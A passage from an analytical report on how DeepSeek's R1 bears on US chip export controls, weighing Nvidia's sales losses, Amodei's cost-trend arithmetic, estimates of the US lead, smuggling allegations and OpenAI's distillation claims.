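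By October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to zero and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). The following spring he said the policy had "largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, which noted that he was counting only Nvidia's direct sales. In May 2026 he said in an interview that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei (eWeek, 2026, *Jensen Huang*).

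Besides costing Nvidia revenue, Huang argued, the controls help Chinese chipmakers. AI developers write software for a particular family of chips, and most use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Chinese developers who depend on CUDA would find it expensive to switch to Huawei, but they have to switch if they can't buy Nvidia's chips. Their orders then give Chinese chipmakers money and users who find and fix problems. Huang thought American companies should stay in China to keep the world's developers working on American technology.

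The leaked minutes give some support to this. DeepSeek was using its own programming language to rely less on CUDA, reportedly with a performance loss of only 1% to 2%. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He added that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

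But R1 is weak evidence for Huang's position, since DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips. It is relevant mainly because an efficient model can run acceptably on weaker hardware, which makes Chinese chips more useful.

Losing the Chinese market did not obviously damage Nvidia either. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China were "essentially nil" in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Its total revenue that quarter was still a record $57.0 billion, up 62% from a year earlier. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* estimated the Chinese revenue at risk at $17 billion. Losing that revenue did not leave Nvidia short of funds for research.

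The lost sales had other causes besides American rules. TechRadar also mentioned Chinese bans on Nvidia's chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that large Chinese orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). If Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, looser American rules might have won back only some of the sales.

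Huang was also talking about market share, which doesn't measure how much computing power China has. Huawei can win most of a market that is short of chips. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could produce in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These replies do not refute Huang's central point that the controls encouraged China to replace American chips. US officials had largely accepted it. Rhodium wrote that by early 2025 Washington took faster Chinese self-reliance for granted and considered the controls worthwhile anyway. The disagreement is over whether Washington was right to consider them worthwhile. Selling China more chips would have slowed the growth of Nvidia's Chinese competitors, but it would also have given DeepSeek the computing power that Liang said it lacked. Nvidia would benefit from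 those sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic would face stronger rivals.

### Ideas that spread faster than chips

Export controls on chips do not stop people from reading a paper or downloading a model. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, made this point in *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership* and argued that DeepSeek had got around the controls by using open models. The institute did not want the government to restrict open models in response, because American developers benefit from them too.

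The article got some important facts wrong. It said DeepSeek had used Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama to give R1 its reasoning ability, when DeepSeek had used R1's outputs to improve versions of Qwen and Llama. It also said DeepSeek had not used export-controlled chips, but the H800 had been controlled since October 2023, though DeepSeek could buy it lawfully before then.

Liang had already made a better version of the argument. In 2023 he told 暗涌Waves that no company could quickly gain a crushing technical advantage in language models, which rested on published papers and code. A year later he told ChinaTalk's source that any protection from secrecy was temporary, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. The history of o1 supports his view, since OpenAI's secrecy did not stop DeepSeek from matching much of the model's performance within months.

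But Liang also said that copying a technology takes time and money even when it holds no secrets, and for AI much of that money goes on chips. DeepSeek had a model but struggled to supply it to users. Rhodium found that the app's growth stalled soon after January 2025 because DeepSeek had too little computing power for its new users. From late December to late February, DeepSeek's paid service for developers ran at full performance only about 94% of the time.

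The spread of ideas is therefore a good reason to doubt that chip controls can keep Chinese models far behind for long. But it doesn't imply that chips are unimportant, because those with more chips can do more with a published method.

### Controls that work but miss their aim

Some writers thought both sides were partly right. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* accepted that the controls had created serious obstacles for Chinese developers, and cited Liang's complaints as evidence. But it argued that "the success of export controls could lead to the policy's failure," because the country that gains most from AI may be the one that uses it most widely, not the one with the best model. On this view, the controls could have helped China put AI to wider use by pushing its companies toward cheap models that run on modest chips.

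The Diplomat pointed out that Chinese internet services, carmakers, schools and governments had adopted DeepSeek's models in less than two months. ChinaTalk later called much of this adoption a fad, though some business customers stayed. R1's weights were also open to everyone, so American companies could use the same cheap model. The argument depends on China having gained more from cheap models than other countries did, and quick adoption in early 2025 does not show that.

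Rhodium approached the matter by examining what US policy took for granted. In February 2025 it identified five assumptions that it thought might not hold:

- Chip controls would throttle China's own chip production and widen the American lead in hardware.
- The United States could confine Chinese AI companies to their home market.
- It could use its dominance in AI technology to make other countries dependent on it.
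- It could protect its huge investments in frontier models from foreign imitators.
- Demand for energy would grow exponentially along with demand for AI.

R1 most weakened the assumptions that the controls would confine Chinese companies and protect American investments, because developers around the world could download it and it cut short the advantage OpenAI had gained from o1. Rhodium's doubts about chip production rested mostly on other evidence. Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing the chipmaking machines they had sold to China, and news of the ban on high-bandwidth memory had leaked six months early, giving Huawei time to stockpile the memory.

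Rhodium regarded better methods as a complement to more chips and did not conclude that compute had become less important. Its report is therefore more a criticism of how much Washington expected from the controls than an argument for dropping them.

### Readings in China

Chinese state media presented the controls as futile. China Daily's *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief* (Ma, 2025) repeated Huang's verdict on the day he gave it. In October 2026, an editorial in the state-run Global Times said an American ban had "done nothing to slow the progress" of Chinese models. People's Daily reprinted it as *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026).

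The ban was an order to remove DeepSeek's products from US government systems. Its stated purpose was to protect data, so it could hardly have slowed DeepSeek's research. The editorial repeated the $6 million figure for R1 and claimed that DeepSeek had overtaken the top American models, based mainly on one web programming ranking. According to the leaked minutes, Liang had said a few months earlier that his company was at least a year behind.

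In *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, Lim (2025) reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was also confident that open-source design and new ways of packaging chips would let China cope with the controls. Huawei sells the chips that Chinese companies buy when they cannot get Nvidia's, so he had a commercial reason to reassure them.

People who work with the chips tended to be less optimistic. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, where engineers put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the international leaders and one rated them "less than H100". Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. They also lost engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips.

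Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part of the report, found that Chinese laboratories had adapted to the chip shortage. He judged that the controls were "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", because Chinese companies would keep the workarounds they had developed even if Washington reversed its rules. Several people told him that the shortage also made AI less safe, because laboratories with few chips cut back on testing. They had an interest in saying so, as export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies had become their main grievance against the United States, ahead of tariffs.

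## The case that R1 confirmed an American lead of several months

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He had called for tighter export controls a few weeks earlier, and now wrote that DeepSeek's releases made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He thought V3 and R1 were roughly what people who followed the field should have expected by then, and so gave no reason to think chips mattered less.

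### Amodei's argument

Amodei began with scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute reliably perform better. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods lower the cost of reaching every score. If a new method doubles what each chip achieves, reaching 40% costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds such savings, most of them small, some around twofold and a few around tenfold. He guessed that together they cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold each year.

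He saw V3 as fitting this falling curve. It performed nearly as well as American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and it cost a good deal less to train, as a newer model should. What was new was that a Chinese company had demonstrated the saving first, which he called geopolitically significant.

R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that companies still spent little on it, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore make a good reasoning model. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000, which fits his account. Amodei expected this period to end quickly because companies would soon spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

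The rest of Amodei's argument was a forecast. He wrote that more capable models are so valuable that companies spend what they save through efficiency on training better ones. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If Chinese companies had them too, he feared that China would direct more of its talent and money to military uses and take "a commanding lead". If they did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

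On this view, the controls need only prevent purchases on a very large scale. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He told ChinaTalk that a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the rules weren't meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands. He also wanted the government to ban the H20. The Decoder reported that Anthropic repeated that request in March because the H20 is good at generating text, which is a large part of reinforcement learning.

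V3 and R1 are evidence only for the first half of this argument. Someone could accept that V3 was ordinary progress and still doubt that AI would surpass people by 2027, or that doing so would take millions of chips.

### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei supported his claim about V3 with a short calculation:

expected saving = rᵗ × q

Here *r* is the factor by which costs fall each year, *t* is the number of years between the two models, and *q* adjusts for the newer model being worse. Amodei set *r* at 4 and *q* at 2. A *q* of 2 means Anthropic could have reached V3's level with half the compute it used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In his coding example, where spending ten times as much adds 20 percentage points, spending twice as much adds about six. With the models a year apart, the expected saving is 4 × 2, or eightfold.

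If Sonnet cost $30 million, which fits Amodei's "a few $10M's", an eightfold saving would put V3's cost at $3.75 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, a 5.4-fold saving. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The result depends heavily on the inputs. In 2020 Amodei's own team estimated that better algorithms reduced costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. He also allowed up to a year between the models, although by his dates they were trained 7 to 10 months apart. The table shows what V3 should have cost under different assumptions, if Sonnet cost $30 million and *q* is 2.

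| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Expected cost if 12 months apart | Expected cost if 7 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Amodei's guess for 2025 | $3.8 million | $6.7 million |
| 3 times | Epoch AI's estimate for algorithms | $5.0 million | $7.9 million |
| 1.68 times | Amodei's team in 2020 | $8.9 million | $11.1 million |

At the fourfold rate, V3 cost somewhat more or somewhat less than expected, depending on the gap between the models. At the 2020 rate, it cost only half to two-thirds of the expected amount, which would make DeepSeek's engineering unusually good.

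The 2020 rate is probably too low. It leaves out improvements in hardware and engineering, and Amodei thought progress had sped up since. In the RAND commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write that better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, and that the hardware performance a given sum buys doubles every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplied together, these give Amodei's fourfold rate. But DeepSeek used a chip of the same generation as the H100, which many American companies were also using, so it may have gained little from newer hardware. Without the hardware gain, V3 should have cost $5.3 million to $8.2 million.

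Amodei's *q* is harder to defend. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which V3 scores 133.1. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in June 2024 scores 130.0, and the October update scores 134.3. Amodei's training dates fit the June version, which V3 slightly outscored. The margins of error are wide, and Sonnet may have been better at the real-world coding that Amodei emphasised. But if the two models were equally good, *q* is 1, and even at the fourfold rate V3 should have cost $7.5 million to $13.4 million. DeepSeek would then have beaten the trend by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4.

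Amodei was therefore right that V3 did not revolutionize the cost of AI, but the evidence that it fell short of the trend is weak, and V3 could just as easily have been somewhat ahead of it.

His calculation also doesn't cover R1's price, which was about a 27th of o1's. In a letter to the US government that March, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, the price should have roughly halved in the four months between OpenAI first offering a version of o1 and R1's release. R1 was priced far below that trend, though OpenAI's high profit margin on o1 probably explains much of the difference.

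### How far R1 was behind

Amodei's estimate of a 7 to 10 month lag applied to DeepSeek-V3. He gave no figure for R1, which he thought had results similar to o1's. R1's lag behind o1 can be anything from weeks to months, depending on the date from which it is measured.

| Comparison | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 after the full o1 | 17 December 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 34 days |
| R1 after o1-preview, the first version of o1 | 12 September 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
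| V3 after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by release | 20 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 6.2 months |
| First Chinese model to outscore o1 on Epoch AI's index | 17 December 2024 | 25 July 2025 | 7.2 months |
| V3 after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by training | Early 2024 | November to December 2024 | 7 to 10 months |

On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores 139.7, between o1-preview at 135.8 and o1 at 142.7. The 34-day estimate of the lead is too short because R1 did not fully match o1. The first Chinese model to score above o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released in July 2025. The estimate of 4.3 months is too long because R1 was better than o1-preview.

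The lag between two models is hard to measure because new models appear at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 describes measuring it from the release of the nearest leading model above the follower, from the release of the nearest one below, or against a smooth trend, and prefers the trend. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models improved by about 14 points a year, so the 3 points between R1 and o1 represent about two and a half months of progress. Adding the five weeks between the two releases gives a lag of a little over three and a half months.

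People also disagree about the size of the lead because some count from training and others from release. Amodei counted from training, which is closer to when a company first had the ability. But only the company knows those dates, and both sides held models back. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out. DeepSeek used the reasoning of an early R1-type model to train V3, so it had that model before it released V3.

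Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. R1 was near the short end of that range. "Several months" fairly describes the American lead in January 2025, but the lead in reasoning models was probably about half the 7 to 10 months that Amodei gave for V3.

### What the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said

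Sam Altman's public comments changed with his audience. On the day of the market fall, he called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and said more compute was "more important now than ever before" for OpenAI's mission, according to Business Recorder. Three days later, at an event in Washington, he called the reaction "wildly overstated" because OpenAI had reached R1's level "quite some time ago", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*. Then, answering questions on Reddit, he said OpenAI would make better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", Fortune (2025) reported.

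By March, OpenAI was telling the government in a letter that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". In the same letter it said R1 was at best on par with several American models, so its opinion of R1 had not risen. But it was now asking Washington to override state AI laws and protect its access to copyrighted training data, and a narrow lead made those requests look more urgent. In January, OpenAI had been promoting the Stargate infrastructure project and had reason to play down a cheap rival. Altman's Reddit remark is probably the best guide to what he thought, since he conceded something that did not help his company.

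Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more dismissive. On 9 February he said that DeepSeek's model was probably the best work from China but contained "no actual new scientific advance", according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work’ out of China*. He praised the engineering and said the model had geopolitical implications, Quartz reported. The next day he told Bloomberg that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" and that Google's Gemini was more efficient, though "we just don't talk about it very much" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*).

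Hassabis gave no figures for Gemini, so nobody outside Google could check the comparison. He also disagreed with Amodei about how original the work was. Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations", and CSIS concluded that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques privately, but that others were new. All three thought DeepSeek's efficiency fitted the existing trend, which could be true even if its methods were new.

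### Controls that act with a delay

Other supporters relied more on timing than on the trend in costs. Lin and Heim of RAND argued that R1 exposed a mistake in the first rule, which had allowed H800 sales to China until officials corrected it in October 2023. They wrote that if the government had banned the H800 from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's.

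The corrected rule would have made V3 harder to train and could have raised DeepSeek's costs considerably, but it might not have made training impossible. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about two months. If training time depends only on processing speed, it would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same time. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024.

*DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, explains why the effect should grow and concludes that "export controls require patience". The 2023 rule set a fixed limit on chip performance, but Nvidia's best chips improve with each generation, and each generation takes two or three years to develop and deliver. The gap between what Chinese companies can lawfully buy and what everyone else can buy therefore widens without any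 change to the rule. The chips in Chinese stockpiles also age and need replacing. When R1 appeared, Nvidia had only just begun delivering Blackwell, the first new generation since the rule.

This argument works only if China cannot make good chips itself. RAND researchers were confident that it could not. Huawei's Ascend 910B, from 2022, was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which he considered almost irrelevant because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest.

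Gregory Allen of CSIS supported the controls but was more worried. His sources said the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for front companies acting for Huawei. Huawei combines two of these in each Ascend 910C, and about a quarter of the finished chips fail, so the stock was enough for about 750,000 working chips. Each reportedly delivers 60% of an H100's performance when running models. Allen expected China to have millions of Huawei chips within a year or two, though he thought they would be far worse than Nvidia's for training.

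If he was right, China would pass Amodei's test of getting "millions of chips" and still have much less useful compute than the United States. A chip count is too crude unless it also accounts for what each chip can do.

### What China would have done without controls

Allen's main reply to the critics was that they should have compared Chinese AI with what it would have been without the controls, not with American AI. Before the controls, Chinese companies spent nearly as much on data centres as American ones and published nearly as many highly cited papers. He thought it "entirely possible" that China would have been ahead without the controls.

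He also pointed out, as few others in the debate did, that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each chip it sold to China would have meant one fewer for its other customers, most of whom were American. During the shortage, the controls therefore helped American developers directly as well as holding back Chinese ones.

The point about supply is convincing for 2022 to 2024, but the claim that China might have been ahead is speculation. Allen also cited Liang as saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times the compute for the same result. Allen attributed this to their use of H800s, but in the July 2024 interview Liang had blamed weaker training methods and poorer use of data, so his estimate doesn't measure the effect of the controls.

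In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (2025), Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, judged export controls by a different standard. He wrote that the method behind reasoning models was an algorithmic discovery, which "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". He thought the controls were always unlikely to stop one company from matching one benchmark, but that they could deny China the computing power to serve AI to millions or billions of people, which is where he thought AI's economic and military value lies.

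This defence fits the facts about R1 better than the claim that DeepSeek's success came only from a loophole. But it is less ambitious than the aim officials stated in October 2023, which was to deny China the means to train frontier models with military uses. Judged by that aim, people who treat a Chinese frontier model as unavoidable concede much of the critics' case.

### Whether several months is enough

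Even if everyone had agreed on the size of the lead, it might have been too small to be useful. The best reason to think so came from Amodei, who told ChinaTalk that he worried about a race in which neither country could stop to make its AI safe without falling behind. His solution was for the United States to have a lead large enough to allow a pause. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said. The United States could then spend six months of that on safety and still be ahead.

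A lead of 7 to 10 months would leave only one to four months after such a pause. With R1's lag of less than four months, China would overtake the United States before the pause ended. By Amodei's standard, then, R1 showed that the existing lead was too short. He could reply that this is why he wanted tighter controls. But Allen, who also supported the controls, thought that even the toughest ones could not realistically keep the United States more than one or two years ahead, and the lead Amodei wanted was at the top of that range.

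Amodei's other answer was that a short lead could matter a lot if it came at the right moment. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a company six months ahead may make more progress in those months than its rival made in the previous two years. This is possible, but it assumes that the rival can't quickly copy the results. DeepSeek had come close to o1 within months, although OpenAI kept its method secret. To keep such a lead, American companies would need an advantage harder to copy than a training method, and Amodei was relying on chips to provide it.

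### Amodei's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to its models, and DeepSeek was giving away a model that competed with them, so controls that limit DeepSeek's access to chips help Anthropic. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* presented the CEO's position as a choice between "all powerful American-owned AI as opposed to all powerful Chinese-owned AI".

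Amodei's interest does not make his argument wrong. He had called for stricter controls before R1, and researchers at RAND and CSIS, which do not sell AI models, reached similar conclusions. Nvidia had an equally large interest on the other side. The conflict of interest matters most where readers have to trust Amodei's word. Only Anthropic knew what Sonnet had cost and when it was trained, the fourfold rate was Amodei's guess, and he chose the factor of two by which V3 supposedly fell short. His conclusion that DeepSeek was no better than the trend depends on these inputs. The RAND figures support the fourfold rate, but no independent evidence supports the factor of two.

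### What would count against the controls

When DeepSeek nearly caught up, supporters of the export controls said that the controls needed more time or fewer loopholes. They would have said that the controls were working if Chinese companies had fallen far behind, and neither outcome can be evidence for the policy if both are counted in its favor.

The objection is fair against anyone who claimed that R1 proved the controls right. An event is evidence for a view only if the event was more likely if that view was true. Suppose that, in late 2024, a model like R1 had a 60% chance of appearing if the controls were useless and a 50% chance if they worked slowly. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after R1, have thought it about 55% likely that the controls were useless. R1 would then have been weak evidence against the controls.

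Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's reported mixture of chips showed the controls "actually working and adapting", since without them the company would probably have had a full fleet of H100s. The mixture suggests that the controls changed what DeepSeek bought. But the H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so the change in purchases is weak evidence that the controls changed what DeepSeek could do.

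Supporters have a better reply to the charge that they made up the delay to explain R1 away. Officials had concluded by December 2022 that the H800 was defeating the policy, and they banned it 15 months before R1 appeared. The delay argument also leads to predictions that could prove wrong, especially in 2026 and 2027, the years Amodei considered decisive.

| Claim | Who made it | Result that would count against it |
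|---|---|---|
| Access to chips decides who leads | Amodei | Chinese models keep pace with a small fraction of American compute |
| Reasoning models soon become too expensive for most companies to match | Amodei | Companies with modest budgets still match the best ones years later |
| The controls bite harder as chips improve and stockpiles age | Foundation for American Innovation | The lead stays the same or shrinks after Blackwell fills American data centres |
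| Huawei's chips remain uncompetitive | RAND | Huawei makes large numbers of chips suitable for training frontier models |
| The controls limit how widely China can use AI | Ball | Chinese companies serve AI on the same scale as American ones |

Amodei's claim was about "well-enforced" controls, so if China keeps up despite them, a supporter could blame poor enforcement. The number of advanced chips that reach China can help test that explanation. If China keeps up with few of them, compute matters less than Amodei thought. If it keeps up because smugglers and foreign data centres supply it with huge numbers, he may be right about compute, but the controls as the government enforces them have failed.

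## Allegations that DeepSeek used banned chips and copied American models

Most of the argument over R1 relied on DeepSeek's own account of how it made the model. American officials and companies disputed that account, alleging that DeepSeek had smuggled chips and had trained its models on the outputs of American ones. If R1 needed smuggled chips, it is poor evidence of what a company can do within the export controls. If it needed American outputs, DeepSeek could not have made it until an American company had built something similar.

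### The chip allegations of 2025

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang claimed, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Nvidia's statement on the market fall said instead that DeepSeek had used "compute that is fully export control compliant", according to The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*. By the end of that week, the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used banned chips, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips, source says* (2025). Amodei wrote that some of DeepSeek's chips "seem very likely to have been smuggled", but he took his breakdown of the chips from SemiAnalysis.

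In findings published on 16 April 2025, the US House of Representatives' bipartisan Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. The word "currently" matters because Nvidia had once been free to sell China every type of chip on the committee's list except the H100, which made up 10,000 of the 60,000 chips. The committee took these numbers from SemiAnalysis. It was more cautious in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), writing only that the chips "may have been obtained" in breach of the controls.

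The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Reuters later described the charge as fraud and attributed the link with DeepSeek to local media. Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue but the shipping destination for only 2%. The committee thought this gap might point to diversion to China, while Nvidia said that many customers buy through their Singapore offices for use in the West. Neither explanation would show whether DeepSeek itself obtained banned chips.

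In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to get around the export controls through companies in Southeast Asia. NDTV ran the fullest version of the story under the headline *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, but the official declined to say whether the attempt had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". DeepSeek did not respond.

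These statements conflict less than they seem to. "Access" can include renting, and a Chinese company that was not on a US blacklist could generally rent H100s in a foreign data centre without breaking the rules. Nvidia's denial was about the chips DeepSeek had used, not any others DeepSeek might have owned.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged using A100s for early experiments on a smaller model. This is no evidence of smuggling, because DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first licence requirement. Some readers nevertheless took it as an admission that DeepSeek had used banned chips.

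### Why V3 probably trained on H800s

V3's design is the best evidence that DeepSeek told the truth about its main training run. The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers did much extra work to get around them. A team with H100s would have had much less reason to do this. CSIS, which credits the argument to the industry analyst Ben Thompson, thought it strongly suggested that DeepSeek had many H800s and that a developer could train a model as good as V3 on H800s alone.

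The argument doesn't rule out H100s. Software written for the H800 also runs on the H100, and because the two chips calculate at the same speed, DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours would be plausible for either. CSIS also pointed out that DeepSeek had a reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of US law.

But DeepSeek had little reason to use smuggled chips for V3. Large smuggling operations were under way by early 2024, so it could have bought H100s by the time it trained the model. But the run needed 2,048 chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 10,000 H800s. CSIS, citing reporting by The Information, wrote that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while H800s could be bought legally, because they were good enough.

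In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. His letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quoted an internal Nvidia report: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same sentence appears in the abstract of DeepSeek's own technical report on V3, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it rather than checked the figure themselves.

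Moolenaar's use of the quotation is more informative. His committee had good reason to look for illicit chips and had obtained Nvidia's records. Yet he complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from H800s, and did not claim that V3 had needed better chips.

The evidence about which chips DeepSeek used is weaker for the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, because nothing in that method depends on slow links. CSIS mentioned Chinese news reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, while DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s. Even a fleet "far smaller" than 50,000 could easily include 512 H100s. But this stage took only about 5% of the total GPU-hours, so using H100s for it would have made little difference to what DeepSeek needed to build R1.

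DeepSeek therefore most likely trained V3 on lawful H800s and also had some H100s. Nobody has published evidence of how many H100s it had or what it did with them.

### Allegations about later chips

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) noted that the story relied on unnamed sources. Nvidia called the claims unsubstantiated and "far-fetched" but promised to look into any credible tip, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*.

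In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). This time Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond.

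Nvidia's general assurances had also become less persuasive. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted that remark with US prosecutions over $160 million worth of H100s and H200s and $510 million worth of servers. None of the cases she listed concerned DeepSeek.

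The closest thing to an admission is Liang Wenfeng's reported remark to investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The remark comes from unconfirmed minutes of July 2026 and includes no purchase date. The allegations about Blackwell chips cannot apply to R1, because Nvidia had only just begun delivering those chips when R1 came out. They matter for judging DeepSeek's later models and how well the government enforces its rules.

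### OpenAI's case that DeepSeek copied it

OpenAI was cautious at first, saying on 29 January 2025 that it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had begun investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI claims DeepSeek distilled US models to gain an edge*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was less cautious, saying that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

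Distillation is a normal technique, and American companies use it to make small versions of their own models. OpenAI complained because its terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models from its outputs. The House committee called DeepSeek's methods "unlawful" in the summary of its April 2025 report, but went on to describe a breach of terms of service. CSIS cited a law firm that doubted whether legal remedies for such a breach would protect the original developer.

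The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models, after meetings with companies that expressed "high confidence" that it had. OpenAI's written statement to the committee made several separate claims:

- DeepSeek employees had got past OpenAI's safeguards to obtain reasoning from its models.
- R1's reasoning had structures and phrases like those of OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.

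OpenAI keeps records of who uses its service, so it was in a good position to know whether the first and third claims were true, but it published none of those records. Outsiders couldn't check the second claim because OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, so they had nothing to compare with R1's. Similar phrases could also have arisen because both companies used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero began writing "wait" much more often during that training.

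Other evidence was public but ambiguous. CSIS thought the case for distillation "quite strong" because DeepSeek's models, when asked what they were, often answered that they were ChatGPT. Such answers show that text from ChatGPT had reached the training data, but not how it got there. By 2024 people had posted many ChatGPT answers online, and any company that collected web pages would have collected some. A model's mistake about its name also does not show where it learned to reason. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* argued from motive and opportunity that distillation was likely, "given the incentives and widely available methods".

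### DeepSeek's answer

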